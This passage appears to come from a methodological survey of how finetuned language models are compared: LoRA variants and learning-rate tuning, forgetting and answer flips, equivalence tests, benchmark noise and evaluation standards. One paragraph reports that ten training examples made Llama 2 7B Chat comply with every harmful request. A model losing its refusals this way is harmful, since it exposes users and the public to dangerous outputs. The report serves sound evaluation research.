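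LoRA preserved older abilities better, which Biderman and colleagues measured by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science (HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande). After training on the Python files, LoRA at rank 256 scored 61.7% and full finetuning 54.5%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, but that it can forget more than full finetuning at high learning rates.

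### The variants and their published gains

Many researchers have tried to improve LoRA while keeping its memory and compute use low. Several variants change the starting values of the two matrices it adds, B and A. Some use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple components and orders them by size.

- **PiSSA** starts B and A from the largest components of the original weight matrix and freezes the rest.
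- **MiLoRA** starts them from the smallest components instead.
- **LoRA-GA** chooses starting values that make the first training step resemble a step of full finetuning.
- **DoRA** separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction, uses LoRA to change the direction, and trains the lengths separately.

PiSSA and MiLoRA take opposite approaches, yet the papers that introduced them report gains over ordinary LoRA on the same benchmarks. Some of these gains are large. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the PiSSA paper reported an improvement of around 10% on GSM8K.

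Lee and colleagues suspected that the training settings explained many of these gains, so they examined 64 papers that compare a new method with ordinary LoRA. In 46 of them, the researchers had used a fixed learning rate, though Lee and colleagues counted the rate as tuned only if the researchers had tried at least three values for ordinary LoRA. Researchers varied the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per training step) and the rank together in only one paper. Lee and colleagues also warn that some researchers tune their own method but take LoRA's settings from earlier work.

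Thorough tuning takes a lot of compute. In a separate study, *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) needed about 1,058 hours of GPU time to find the best learning rate for one method at nine batch sizes, with three training seeds.

### How a single learning rate produces a false winner

Lee and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 7B on programming data with LoRA and PiSSA, both at rank 128 and with a batch size of 16. The model's average score on HumanEval and MBPP depended heavily on the learning rate.

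| Learning rate (millionths) | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30.7 | 35.5 | +4.8 |
| 36 | 31.9 | 37.4 | +5.5 |
| 63 | 34.2 | 36.0 | +1.8 |
| 112 | 37.6 | 36.1 | −1.5 |
| 200 | 37.4 | 33.9 | −3.5 |
| 356 | 36.7 | 28.4 | −8.3 |
| 632 | 29.2 | 17.5 | −11.7 |

A paper that used a learning rate of 2e-5 for both methods would report a gain of almost 5 points for PiSSA, but at 2e-4 it would report a loss of 3.5 points. When each method uses its own best learning rate, the scores are 37.6% and 37.4%.

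The reason is that the best step size depends on how sharply the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, curves around its minimum. Suppose a model has a single weight, w is its distance from the best value, and the loss is ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The slope is λw, so a training step with learning rate η changes the distance to

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

The distance falls to zero in one step if η = 1/λ, and it grows with every step if η is above 2/λ.

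If one method's loss has a curvature of 1 and another's has a curvature of 10, a learning rate of 0.1 brings the second method to the minimum in one step, while the first still has 59% of the distance left after five. At a rate of 0.5, the first has only 3% left after five steps, while the second is 1,024 times as far from the minimum as when it started. The learning rate can therefore make either method look far better than the other, although both can reach the same minimum.

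The same principle seems to apply to real models, which have many weights. On Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that PiSSA's largest curvature at the start of training was about ten times LoRA's. PiSSA's best learning rate on mathematics was a tenth of LoRA's, compared with about a third on Llama 2 7B in the table above. LoRA-GA's curvature was up to 100 times LoRA's, but its best learning rate was about one-eighteenth of LoRA's, so curvature is only a rough guide to the best rate.

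The starting values help to explain the difference. If B and A change by small amounts dB and dA, their product changes by approximately

dB·A + B·dA

In ordinary LoRA, the matrix B starts at zero, so changing the matrix A has no effect at first. PiSSA starts both matrices from the largest components of the original weights, so steps of the same size change the model much more.

A fixed learning rate can also distort comparisons between LoRA ranks. On Gemma 3 1B, the best learning rate at rank 4 was 5.6 times as high as at rank 256. A researcher who used rank 4's best rate for both could easily conclude that a higher rank doesn't help.

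### Ten methods with tuned learning rates

Lee and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants, trying learning rates across about three orders of magnitude. On Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best mathematics scores differed by at most 0.84 points. All ten also reached about the same level on common-sense questions with Gemma 3 1B.

They tested only five methods on the larger Llama 2 models. The table shows each method's best score on Llama 2 7B across all learning rates and batch sizes of 16 and 128. The code scores average HumanEval and MBPP, and the mathematics scores average GSM8K and the harder MATH. Init[AB] is a variant that gives both added matrices random starting values.

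| Method | Code, rank 8 (%) | Code, rank 32 (%) | Code, rank 128 (%) | Math, rank 8 (%) | Math, rank 32 (%) | Math, rank 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 36.1 | 37.7 | 37.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 35.9 |
| DoRA | 33.8 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 33.6 | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Init[AB] | 35.6 | 37.0 | 38.4 | 33.3 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| MiLoRA | 34.0 | 36.1 | 37.4 | 33.6 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| PiSSA | 34.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 34.3 | 35.8 |

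Lee and colleagues report a maximum gap of 1.75 points on code at rank 128 with a batch size of 128. The gaps at ranks 8 and 32 are larger, at 2.3 and 2.7 points, but ordinary LoRA scores highest at both. No variant leads LoRA by more than 0.9 points anywhere in the table.

He, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, based on more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants on 22 language and image tasks. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting, and well-tuned LoRA matched or beat most variants. Lee and colleagues note that this study used only one size of language model, with a fixed rank and training length, so it cannot show whether some variants help under other conditions.

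### Does batch size matter too?

Lee and Lee traced the contradiction between PiSSA and MiLoRA to batch size. They finetuned Llama 2 7B on mathematics and searched for the best learning rate at each batch size. PiSSA did better than MiLoRA with large batches and worse with small ones. Each variant's developers had used the batch sizes that favored their own method. Ordinary LoRA had the highest GSM8K score of the three when each method used its best batch size.

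Changing only the batch size changed accuracy by more than 10 points, partly because it also changed the number of training steps. Each model saw its 100,000 training examples once, which takes 6,250 steps with 16 examples per step but only about 195 with 512. When Lee and Lee instead gave every model 200 steps, larger batches did better up to a point, because the models saw more examples.

The two teams disagree about whether the learning rate or the batch size matters more. Lee and colleagues consider the learning rate far more important. When they tuned it, Gemma 3 1B finetuned with ordinary LoRA scored between 20.0% and 20.5% on mathematics at batch sizes of 16, 64 and 128. Lee and Lee object that the other team tested too few batch sizes and that no learning rate can make up for a bad batch size. The results are compatible, because Lee and colleagues also found that even the best scores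 fell once the batch size reached 256. A comparison at moderate batch sizes mainly needs a good learning rate for each method, while one at very large batch sizes may be misleading even when the learning rates are tuned.

Lee and Lee also respond to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. By their account, the article describes conditions under which LoRA performs about as well as full finetuning. It also reports that LoRA tolerates large batches less well, but describes this as a minor drawback because smaller batches work better for both methods. Lee and Lee found that smaller batches are not always better for LoRA, and that the best batch size grows with the amount of training data. Neither their study nor the comparison by Lee and colleagues included full finetuning, so neither shows how LoRA compares with it.

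### Settings chosen on the test

Lee and colleagues do not mention a separate validation set, so their best scores appear to be the highest scores on the tests themselves. For code at rank 128, each method's score in the table is the best of 18. Biderman and colleagues also used HumanEval and GSM8K to compare learning rates.

Lee and colleagues gave every method about the same number of tries, so much of the resulting upward bias cancels out. But a method that works well at several learning rates has more chances at a lucky score than one that works well at only one. With the noise figures used earlier for HumanEval, the best of three equally good settings would score about 2.4 points too high on average. Averaging HumanEval with MBPP would still leave a bias of at least 1.2 points, which is more than any variant's lead over LoRA in the table.

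The code scores for Llama 2 7B also come from single training runs, and they look noisy. At rank 8 and a batch size of 16, LoRA scored 29.4%, 27.6% and 30.0% at three successive learning rates. The learning rate alone would probably produce a smoother trend.

### Do similar scores mean the methods are equally good?

The code results don't demonstrate an advantage over ordinary LoRA. At rank 128, Init[AB] averaged 38.4% on HumanEval and MBPP and LoRA averaged 36.7%, a gap of 1.75 points before rounding. Each model wrote one program per problem, so the HumanEval gap has a standard error of about 3.8 points, which contributes 1.9 points to the standard error of the average gap. Even if the MBPP scores had no chance error, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap would run from −2.0 to 5.5 points. If the two models' results differed on only a tenth of the HumanEval problems, it would still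 run from −0.7 to 4.2. Init[AB] could therefore be slightly worse than LoRA or several points better.

Leaked HumanEval problems may also have masked differences between the finetuning methods. Lee and colleagues trained on CodeFeedback, and Wang, He and colleagues found heavy overlap with HumanEval in Code-Feedback, a dataset from the same project.

The evidence against large advantages is much stronger, because it comes from several tasks, models and teams. GSM8K alone has eight times as many problems as HumanEval, and Lee and colleagues trained the Qwen and Gemma models three times for each setting. An advantage of 10 points would have been obvious in these results. On Llama 2 7B, even with PiSSA's best learning rate, PiSSA scored slightly below LoRA in mathematics at all three ranks.

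Some methods may still have a small advantage over LoRA. DoRA, Init[AB] and MiLoRA all scored 0.1 to 0.8 points higher than LoRA in mathematics at every rank in the table. These nine comparisons are weak evidence of a real gain because they share the same questions and the same three LoRA scores. But they are at least as consistent with a true advantage of half a point as with no difference.

Some variants have also shown gains in studies that tuned the learning rate. Lee and colleagues point to LoRA-One, a relative of LoRA-GA that they did not test. Its developers reported a gain of about 2% over LoRA on a Llama model after a thorough hyperparameter search. Their paper was one of only two in the audit that tuned both the learning rate and the batch size for ordinary LoRA, so poor tuning is less likely to explain this gain than most published gains. Still, a gain of 2 points would be only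 about half a standard error on HumanEval with one program per problem, and about one and a half standard errors on GSM8K.

There can also be reasons to choose a variant besides accuracy on the new task. MiLoRA's developers designed it to preserve what a model learned in pretraining, and they reported less forgetting than with other methods. Lee and colleagues compared scores only on the skills that the finetuning was meant to improve, so their results cannot confirm or refute that claim.

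## Does an unchanged score show that finetuning kept the model's abilities?

Researchers often check for forgetting by running MMLU or HumanEval before and after finetuning. If the score hardly changes, they can wrongly conclude that the model has kept its abilities, because the test may be too small to detect a loss, or gains on some questions may hide losses on others. They can also overestimate forgetting, because a score can fall even when the model has forgotten very little.

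### How to show that a loss is small

A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. If finetuning truly lowers a model's HumanEval score by 5 points, a typical paired comparison with a standard error of 3.9 points would miss the loss about three times out of four.

An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a loss large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin *m*, the largest difference that would be unimportant, and runs two tests at the 5% level, one against a loss of at least *m* and one against a gain of at least *m*. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval

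loss ± 1.645 × standard error

lies entirely between −m and m. The table applies this to three invented results with a margin of one point.

| Test | Measured loss (points) | Standard error | Significant loss? | 90% interval | Within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.3 | 0.4 | No | −0.4 to 1.0 | Yes, just |
| MMLU, very similar models | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes |
| HumanEval | 0 | 4.0 | No | −6.6 to 6.6 | No |

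The model may have lost more than 6 points even though its HumanEval score did not change. In the middle row, the loss is real but smaller than the margin. A researcher who cares only about losses can ignore the lower end of the interval, and the comparison is then a non-inferiority test.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to set the margin before they see the data. It also recommends a stricter 95% interval, which would reach 1.1 points in the first row and exceed the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own processing, instead reports the smallest margin that the data support. That margin would be about 1.0 point for the first row and 6.6 points for HumanEval.

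*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) calculates how many questions such a test needs. A compressed model typically disagrees with its original on 14% of MMLU questions. At that rate, the test needs 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and 8,656 for a 1-point margin. Singh says these counts give an 80% chance of success if the models are truly equal, but that is correct only for ruling out a loss. Ruling out a gain as well would take about 3,000 and 12,000 questions. MMLU has enough questions for either margin. On HumanEval, ruling out a 2-point loss between two models that disagree on 10% of problems would take about 1,550 problems, more than nine times as many as HumanEval has.

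Researchers rarely use these tests. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the relevant tasks.

### Answers that change while the score stays the same

Even a precisely measured score can stay the same when a model's answers change. If 5% of its MMLU answers go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right, about 1,400 answers have changed but the score has not. The losses may still matter because, as *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* points out, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

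Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes flips. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models, mainly by storing the weights less precisely. In their main comparison, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original on seven benchmarks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

Gains and losses cancel out so well because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so these change more often. This makes up for the wrong answers that change to another wrong option. When Llama 2 70B Chat was right on MMLU, its preferred option was on average 76 percentage points more probable than the runner-up, compared with 43 points when it was wrong. One compression method changed 5% of the model's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones.

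Suppose a model with those rates of change starts with 60% of its answers right. Its answers go from right to wrong on 3% of all questions, and its wrong answers change on about 5% of all questions. If a little over half of the changes to wrong answers make them right, the score stays the same. Random changes would do so only a third of the time, but Dutta and colleagues note that the share is usually higher because some options are more plausible than others.

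Singh found the same pattern in 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals. The typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

Kübler and colleagues object that rounding errors cause flips even in an unchanged model, and that Dutta and colleagues don't test whether their flips are statistically significant. Sampling adds more flips. On average, two runs of the same model differ on a share of questions equal to twice its prediction variance, which is 18% if the model has either a 90% or a 10% chance of answering each question correctly. Researchers can measure this background rate by running the base model twice.

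### Flips after finetuning

Finetuning, unlike compression, is meant to change a model's behavior, but not on unrelated tasks. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) finetuned Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on four unrelated benchmarks. On average, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only 0.05 percentage points.

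In another experiment, they finetuned Qwen3-1.7B at five learning rates on C-STANCE, a text classification task. They also measured retention, the share of previously right answers that were still right after training. The table gives averages over two training seeds.

| Learning rate (millionths) | Change on new task (points) | Average change on four older tasks (points) | Worst change on an older task (points) | Retention (%) |
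|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +12.0 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 97.0 |
| 0.3 | +3.3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 94.7 |
| 1 | +10.5 | −2.0 | −9.6 | 89.6 |
| 3 | +9.7 | −3.0 | −19.6 | 82.2 |
| 10 | −2.1 | −28.0 | −63.2 | 32.9 |

At a learning rate of 3e-6, the model's average score fell by only 3 points, but it wrongly answered almost 18% of the questions it had answered correctly before finetuning, and its accuracy on one task fell by about 20 points.

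*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* counted how many answers flipped between right and wrong in almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training, on 12 benchmarks including MMLU. It tries to subtract flips caused by lucky guesses. For a model that scores 70% on four-option questions both before and after training, its method estimates that 3% of all answers go from right to wrong by luck. This estimate may be too low. If the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, it must be guessing on 40% of questions to score 70%. If it guessed afresh on those same questions after training, 7.5% of all answers would go from right to wrong.

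After this correction, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had lost 5.3% and gained 5.6% on a group of 19 MMLU subjects, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. Finetuning may not have caused all of these losses and gains, because the base model answered MMLU questions directly after seeing solved examples, while the tuned model reasoned step by step without examples. Sampling probably contributed little, since INTELLECT-2, which further training seems to have barely changed, lost only 1.3% and gained 1.4% across all the benchmarks.

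### Losses that are not forgetting

A finetuned model may still know an answer but no longer give it in the form the scoring software expects. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* found that Qwen models further trained on code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when tested with a chat template and no solved examples. They often added code to their responses, which made the answer hard to find. Much of the apparent loss disappeared when the prompt included solved examples.

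Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a similar problem in their Greek finetuning experiments. A software bug left a stray marker in front of a finetuned GPT-OSS model's answers, so the language model grading them marked correct answers as wrong. After they fixed the bug, the results showed a gain instead of a loss. An apparent drop in common-sense ability was also due to a format problem.

If solved examples don't restore the score, retraining the model briefly can show whether the knowledge is still there. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies so that they knew exactly which facts the model had learned. They trained a model on 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then finetuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on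 the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

Zheng and colleagues copied the model at various points during finetuning, briefly retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining couldn't teach the copy facts about the people in the second half, so a high score meant that the finetuned model still had those facts. Retraining brought accuracy back to nearly 100% for the copy made after 150 steps of finetuning and to 96% for the copy made at the end.

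The timing of the test also matters. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model two sets of invented facts, A and B, and then finetuned it only on new facts whose answers resembled those in B. Its recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as the same finetuning continued, and later declined slowly. When the new answers resembled those in both sets, recall of both declined steadily from the start.

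Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moves the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The shift makes these facts inaccessible but leaves the differences between them mostly intact. As the model learns the new facts, the shift shrinks and many of the old ones become accessible again. The later decline is real forgetting, because changes to the representations of individual facts build up. A single score taken during the collapse would greatly overstate the permanent loss.

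Both experiments used invented facts, so they don't show how much of a typical MMLU drop is recoverable. Before comparing MMLU scores, a researcher could give the base and finetuned models the same practice on other multiple-choice questions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with older and newer models.

### Comparing how much two methods forget

Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised finetuning. Besides MMLU and HumanEval, they used four benchmarks: HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and IFEval (following instructions). They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and the older abilities. It matters to compare models that have learned the new task equally well, because a method can cause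 little forgetting just by teaching the model little.

The difference in forgetting between supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning was largest after training on mathematics. Choosing the best results probably didn't create this difference, since the listed settings allow 80 combinations for supervised finetuning and only 10 for reinforcement learning. But the lowest learning rate tried for supervised finetuning was 1e-5, the rate at which Cho and colleagues' model lost most of its older abilities, so lower rates might have reduced the difference.

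Because answer format could affect the benchmark scores, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means the representations have the same structure, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised finetuning. This suggests that supervised finetuning changed more than the answer format. However, in a smaller experiment with image classifiers, the size of the change in internal representations predicted forgetting only moderately well.

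Averaging benchmark scores can hide a loss in one ability. With six equally weighted benchmarks, a 6-point drop on HumanEval lowers the average by only 1 point if the other scores don't change.

### What neither test would notice

MMLU can miss losses even in general knowledge. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting*, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.6% and gained 9.8% on the 19 MMLU subjects. On another benchmark's questions about sports and movie recommendations, it lost 25.3% and gained 3.9%. Using different prompts for the base and tuned models may explain part of this larger loss.

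Neither HumanEval nor MMLU measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Zheng and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which ten training examples taught Llama 2 7B Chat to be completely obedient. Its score on a test of harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals raised the score back to about 99%, although a model that refused every request would also score well on that test.

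Both tests are also in English, so they can't measure whether a model has become worse in other languages. Even a test in the right language can miss changes in how a model writes. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek tests, the original Qwen and GPT-OSS models switched languages 16.4 and 9.7 times per 100 sentences, while the finetuned models never did. A score based on correct answers alone would not have reflected this improvement.

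Most MMLU questions and HumanEval problems are short, so a model could lose the ability to follow a long report or conversation without losing points. Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models whose benchmark accuracy had hardly changed still did clearly worse in two-turn conversations, as judged by GPT-4, if they had many flips (answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right).

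## How should a comparison of finetuned models be run and reported?

Researchers can avoid many of the errors described so far by planning a comparison before they train any models:

1. State the claim and the smallest gap that would matter, because these determine which tests to use and how many questions they need.
2. Choose the tests before seeing any results, so that a lucky score can't influence the choice.
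3. Tune every method with the same number of tries, on validation data separate from the tests, so that neither better settings nor lucky test scores decide the winner.
4. Train each tuned method with several new seeds, because one run per method compares two models, not two methods.
5. Run every model through the same harness, and record its version, the prompts, the chat template and the decoding settings, so that others can repeat the test.
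6. Save every response and its result, because a paired test needs the results for each question.
7. Run the paired test and report the gap with its confidence interval, because a gap that is not significant may still be large.
8. Read a sample of each model's failures, to catch correct answers that the harness rejected.
9. Report every setting and test tried, because the best of many scores is usually too high.

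Official guidance follows a similar order. The US standards institute NIST published a draft guide in January 2026 and describes it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft starts with objectives and the choice of benchmarks, then covers running the tests and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, released the guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026.

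NAAIMES recommends scoring all models' answers the same way, but allows different prompts if the aim is to measure the best each model can do. Two models finetuned on the same data can normally share a prompt in that data's format. For a base model and its finetuned version, it is better to test each model with both models' prompts and report all four scores. NAAIMES advises researchers who adjust a prompt to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

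Saving results question by question also gives a much better estimate of prediction noise. Wang simulated a model that answers 100 questions five times each. Estimating the noise from the results on each question was about 20 times more precise than estimating it from the spread of the five total scores.

### Which tests can detect a small gap?

*Eval-Arena*, an online comparison of thousands of pairs of models, shows how large a score gap has to be in practice to be significant. For each benchmark, the table gives the smallest gap that was significant for any pair and the largest gap that was not. MBPP+ is MBPP with more tests per problem.

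| Test | Questions | Smallest significant gap (points) | Largest nonsignificant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 400 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

*Eval-Arena* also compares the typical gain from doubling a model's size with the noise. The gain was 13 times the noise on MMLU, 1.7 times on LiveCodeBench, 1.1 times on HumanEval and half the noise on HumanEval+. The extra tests in HumanEval+ catch more wrong programs, but the benchmark still has only 164 problems.

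Three newer tests are common replacements for MMLU and HumanEval:

| Test | Size | New questions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | About 12,000 questions, most with ten options | No, published in 2024 | More than half of the questions come from MMLU |
| LiveCodeBench | 400 problems in the edition above, more in later ones | Yes, contest problems with dates | Very hard for small models |
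| BigCodeBench | 1,140 problems that use many Python libraries | No, published in 2024 | Results can depend on library versions |

MMLU-Pro can still distinguish well between small finetuned models. At a score of 40%, the smallest significant gap between two models is about 0.9 points by Wang's rule for paired noise, similar to the gap for MMLU. MMLU-Pro's ten answer options also make lucky guesses less likely. But a model that has memorized MMLU questions has an advantage on MMLU-Pro too.

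Of these tests, BigCodeBench is the most useful for comparing small models on code because it has many problems. By the same rule, a gap of about 2.9 points on BigCodeBench is significant at a score of 50%, compared with 7.7 on HumanEval. But its problems have been public since 2024, so newer base models may have seen them.

LiveCodeBench is better for checking whether a gain comes from leaked problems, because researchers can limit the test to problems published after the model's training data was collected. It is less useful for ranking small models. Wang, He and colleagues finetuned Llama 3 8B on different code datasets, and the resulting models' LiveCodeBench scores differed by at most 4.2 points, which is barely enough to be significant. *Eval-Arena* also found that 24% of LiveCodeBench problems were not solved by any model, so those problems can't help to rank models.

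Using a larger or harder test does not remove the effects of how the test is run. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collects published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 science questions. One source reported 60.2% and another 78.6%, mainly because the first compared the probabilities of the full answers and the second compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Adding questions would make both scores more precise but would not remove the gap caused by the different methods.

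### Signal and noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to judge whether a test is useful for making decisions during pretraining. Developers often train small models on several datasets and use the best dataset for a large model. This works only if the small models rank the datasets in the same order as large models would. The paper defines "decision accuracy" as the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order.

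For each test, they define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores / mean of those scores

The signal comes from different models trained with a similar amount of computation, and the noise comes from successive checkpoints of one training run. Suppose a group of models scores between 30% and 36%, with a mean of 33%, and the last checkpoints of a run also average 33%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is then 6/33, or 0.18, the noise is 0.5/33, or 0.015, and the ratio is 12.

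Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million to 750 million weights, trained on 25 datasets, to predict the ranking of models with about a billion weights. The ratio of a test's signal to its noise explained 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between tests (R² = 0.63), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well. An appendix gives 57% for what appears to be the same calculation.

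The study also tested three ways to improve the ratio:

- **Use less noisy subsets.** The 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than all 57 subjects.
- **Average several checkpoints.** Averaging the last five checkpoints of both small and large models raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average score on 30 tests, but only from 91.5% to 91.6% for MMLU.
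- **Replace accuracy with a continuous measure.** Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. When models with 150 million weights predicted the larger models' ranking, this measure raised decision accuracy from 74.3% to 95.7% on HumanEval and from 89% to 92% on MMLU.

Heineman and colleagues suggest that low ratios may reveal faulty questions. Of the 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of questions have errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But about seven would be there by chance, so this is weak evidence.

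The study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't show that its remedies work for finetuning. Testing only some MMLU subjects could miss forgetting in the others. Averaging checkpoints can smooth out variation within one training run, but it would not reveal that another seed leads to a much worse model, as happened in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiments.

Bits per byte is the riskiest of the three for finetuned models. On HumanEval, it measures how much probability a model assigns to the reference solution. Finetuning that teaches a different programming style could make that solution less probable without making the model's own programs worse. A model that has memorized the solution would score very well. Bits per byte is most useful as an additional check when a model solves too few problems for pass@1 to be informative.

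The framework can also be misleading about a test. For base models with about 7 billion weights, the ratio was 17.4 for MMLU-Pro, 7.2 for HumanEval+, 6.3 for HumanEval and only 3.4 for MMLU. MMLU's low ratio probably comes from one unusual checkpoint. Heineman and colleagues measured the noise over 30 checkpoints and checked how reliable an estimate from five of them would be. For MMLU, about 17% of these noise estimates were far too high, which matches the chance that five checkpoints picked at random from the 30 include a particular one. With the much lower noise measured at 13 billion weights, MMLU's ratio would be about 13.

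### What standard setups prescribe

OLMES is a standard for running ten multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. It fixes the wording of the prompt and the five solved examples, which Gu and colleagues chose by hand so that the correct answers are spread over different letters. It also puts a space before each answer letter in the list of options, so that each letter is the same token there as in the model's answer.

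The standard scores each model twice, once by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters and once by comparing the probabilities of the full answers, and keeps the higher score. This helps with weak base models. While OLMo-7B-0424, a 7-billion-parameter model, was being trained, its letter scores stayed near chance until about 400 billion tokens, but its full-answer scores were already improving.

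Keeping only the higher of the two scores is less suitable for measuring the effect of finetuning. A base model might score higher with full answers and its finetuned version with letters, so the gain would partly reflect the change of method. Reporting both scores for both models avoids this. Gu and colleagues designed OLMES for base models and left the evaluation of finetuned models to future work, including how to divide a prompt into chat messages.

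OLMES also cuts most tests with more than 1,500 questions to a random 1,000, on the grounds that differences in prompt format usually matter more than the extra questions. However, it lists MMLU at its full 14,042 questions. A sample of 1,000 is reasonable for roughly ranking base models, but it would often be too small for comparing two similar finetuned models with the same prompt, because at a score of 50%, a gap of less than about 3 points would not be significant.

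In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), the developers of EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness explain that it does not prescribe which tests to use, but supplies a default setup for each, which users can change. Their results show why the setup has to be recorded. With no solved examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B scored 48.3% on MMLU with one common prompt style and 58.6% with another. GPT-NeoX-20B did better with the first style, scoring 27.6% against 24.5% with the second.

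The two projects disagree about how to average MMLU scores. OLMES uses the macro average, which gives every subject equal weight, because it better represents the range of subjects. The harness's developers consider the micro average correct. They warn that the choice can change a score by several points, but Gu and colleagues found that it usually makes little difference. Researchers who have saved the results for each question can easily report both.

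### A complete design: LoRA against full finetuning

Suppose a team wants to know whether LoRA at rank 256 matches full finetuning when they train an 8-billion-parameter base model on 100,000 programming questions with answers. They decide in advance that a gap of 3 points in programming or 1 point on MMLU would matter. They use BigCodeBench as the main test, HumanEval+ to compare with older papers, and MMLU to check for forgetting. Before training, they remove close copies of the test problems from the data and use the cleaned data for both methods.

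The team tries six learning rates per method, each about three times the one before. The rates run from 0.00001 to 0.003 for LoRA and from 0.000001 to 0.0003 for full finetuning, because *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA's best rate on similar data was about ten times that of full finetuning. Both methods use a batch size of 64, and LoRA's scaling constant α is 512, which worked best at rank 256 in that study. The team uses the 378 problems of MBPP+ as validation data. If a method's best rate is at the end of its range, the team extends the range and tries an extra rate for the other method too.

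Tuning takes 12 training runs. The team then trains five more models with each method, using new seeds and that method's best rate, and tests only these ten models. Each model writes ten programs per problem, or 130,400 programs in total across the two code tests. For MMLU, the harness shows the model five solved examples and then compares the answer letters.

The gap that this design can detect depends on how much scores vary between training seeds. No published measurement fits this exact comparison, so the calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1 point on BigCodeBench and 2 points on HumanEval+. It also uses the earlier example's figures for HumanEval, where data noise adds 1.5 points to the standard error of the gap and prediction noise adds 3.7 with one run and one program. On BigCodeBench's larger set of problems, these shrink to about 0.57 and 1.40 points. The standard error of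 the gap is then

√(2 × 1²/5 + 0.57² + 1.40²/(5 × 10)) = 0.87 points

Multiplying by 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) gives about 2.4 points, the gap that the team has an 80% chance of detecting. The table compares this design with others.

| Training runs per method | Programs per problem | Detectable gap on HumanEval+ (points) | Detectable gap on BigCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.7 | 5.8 |
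| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

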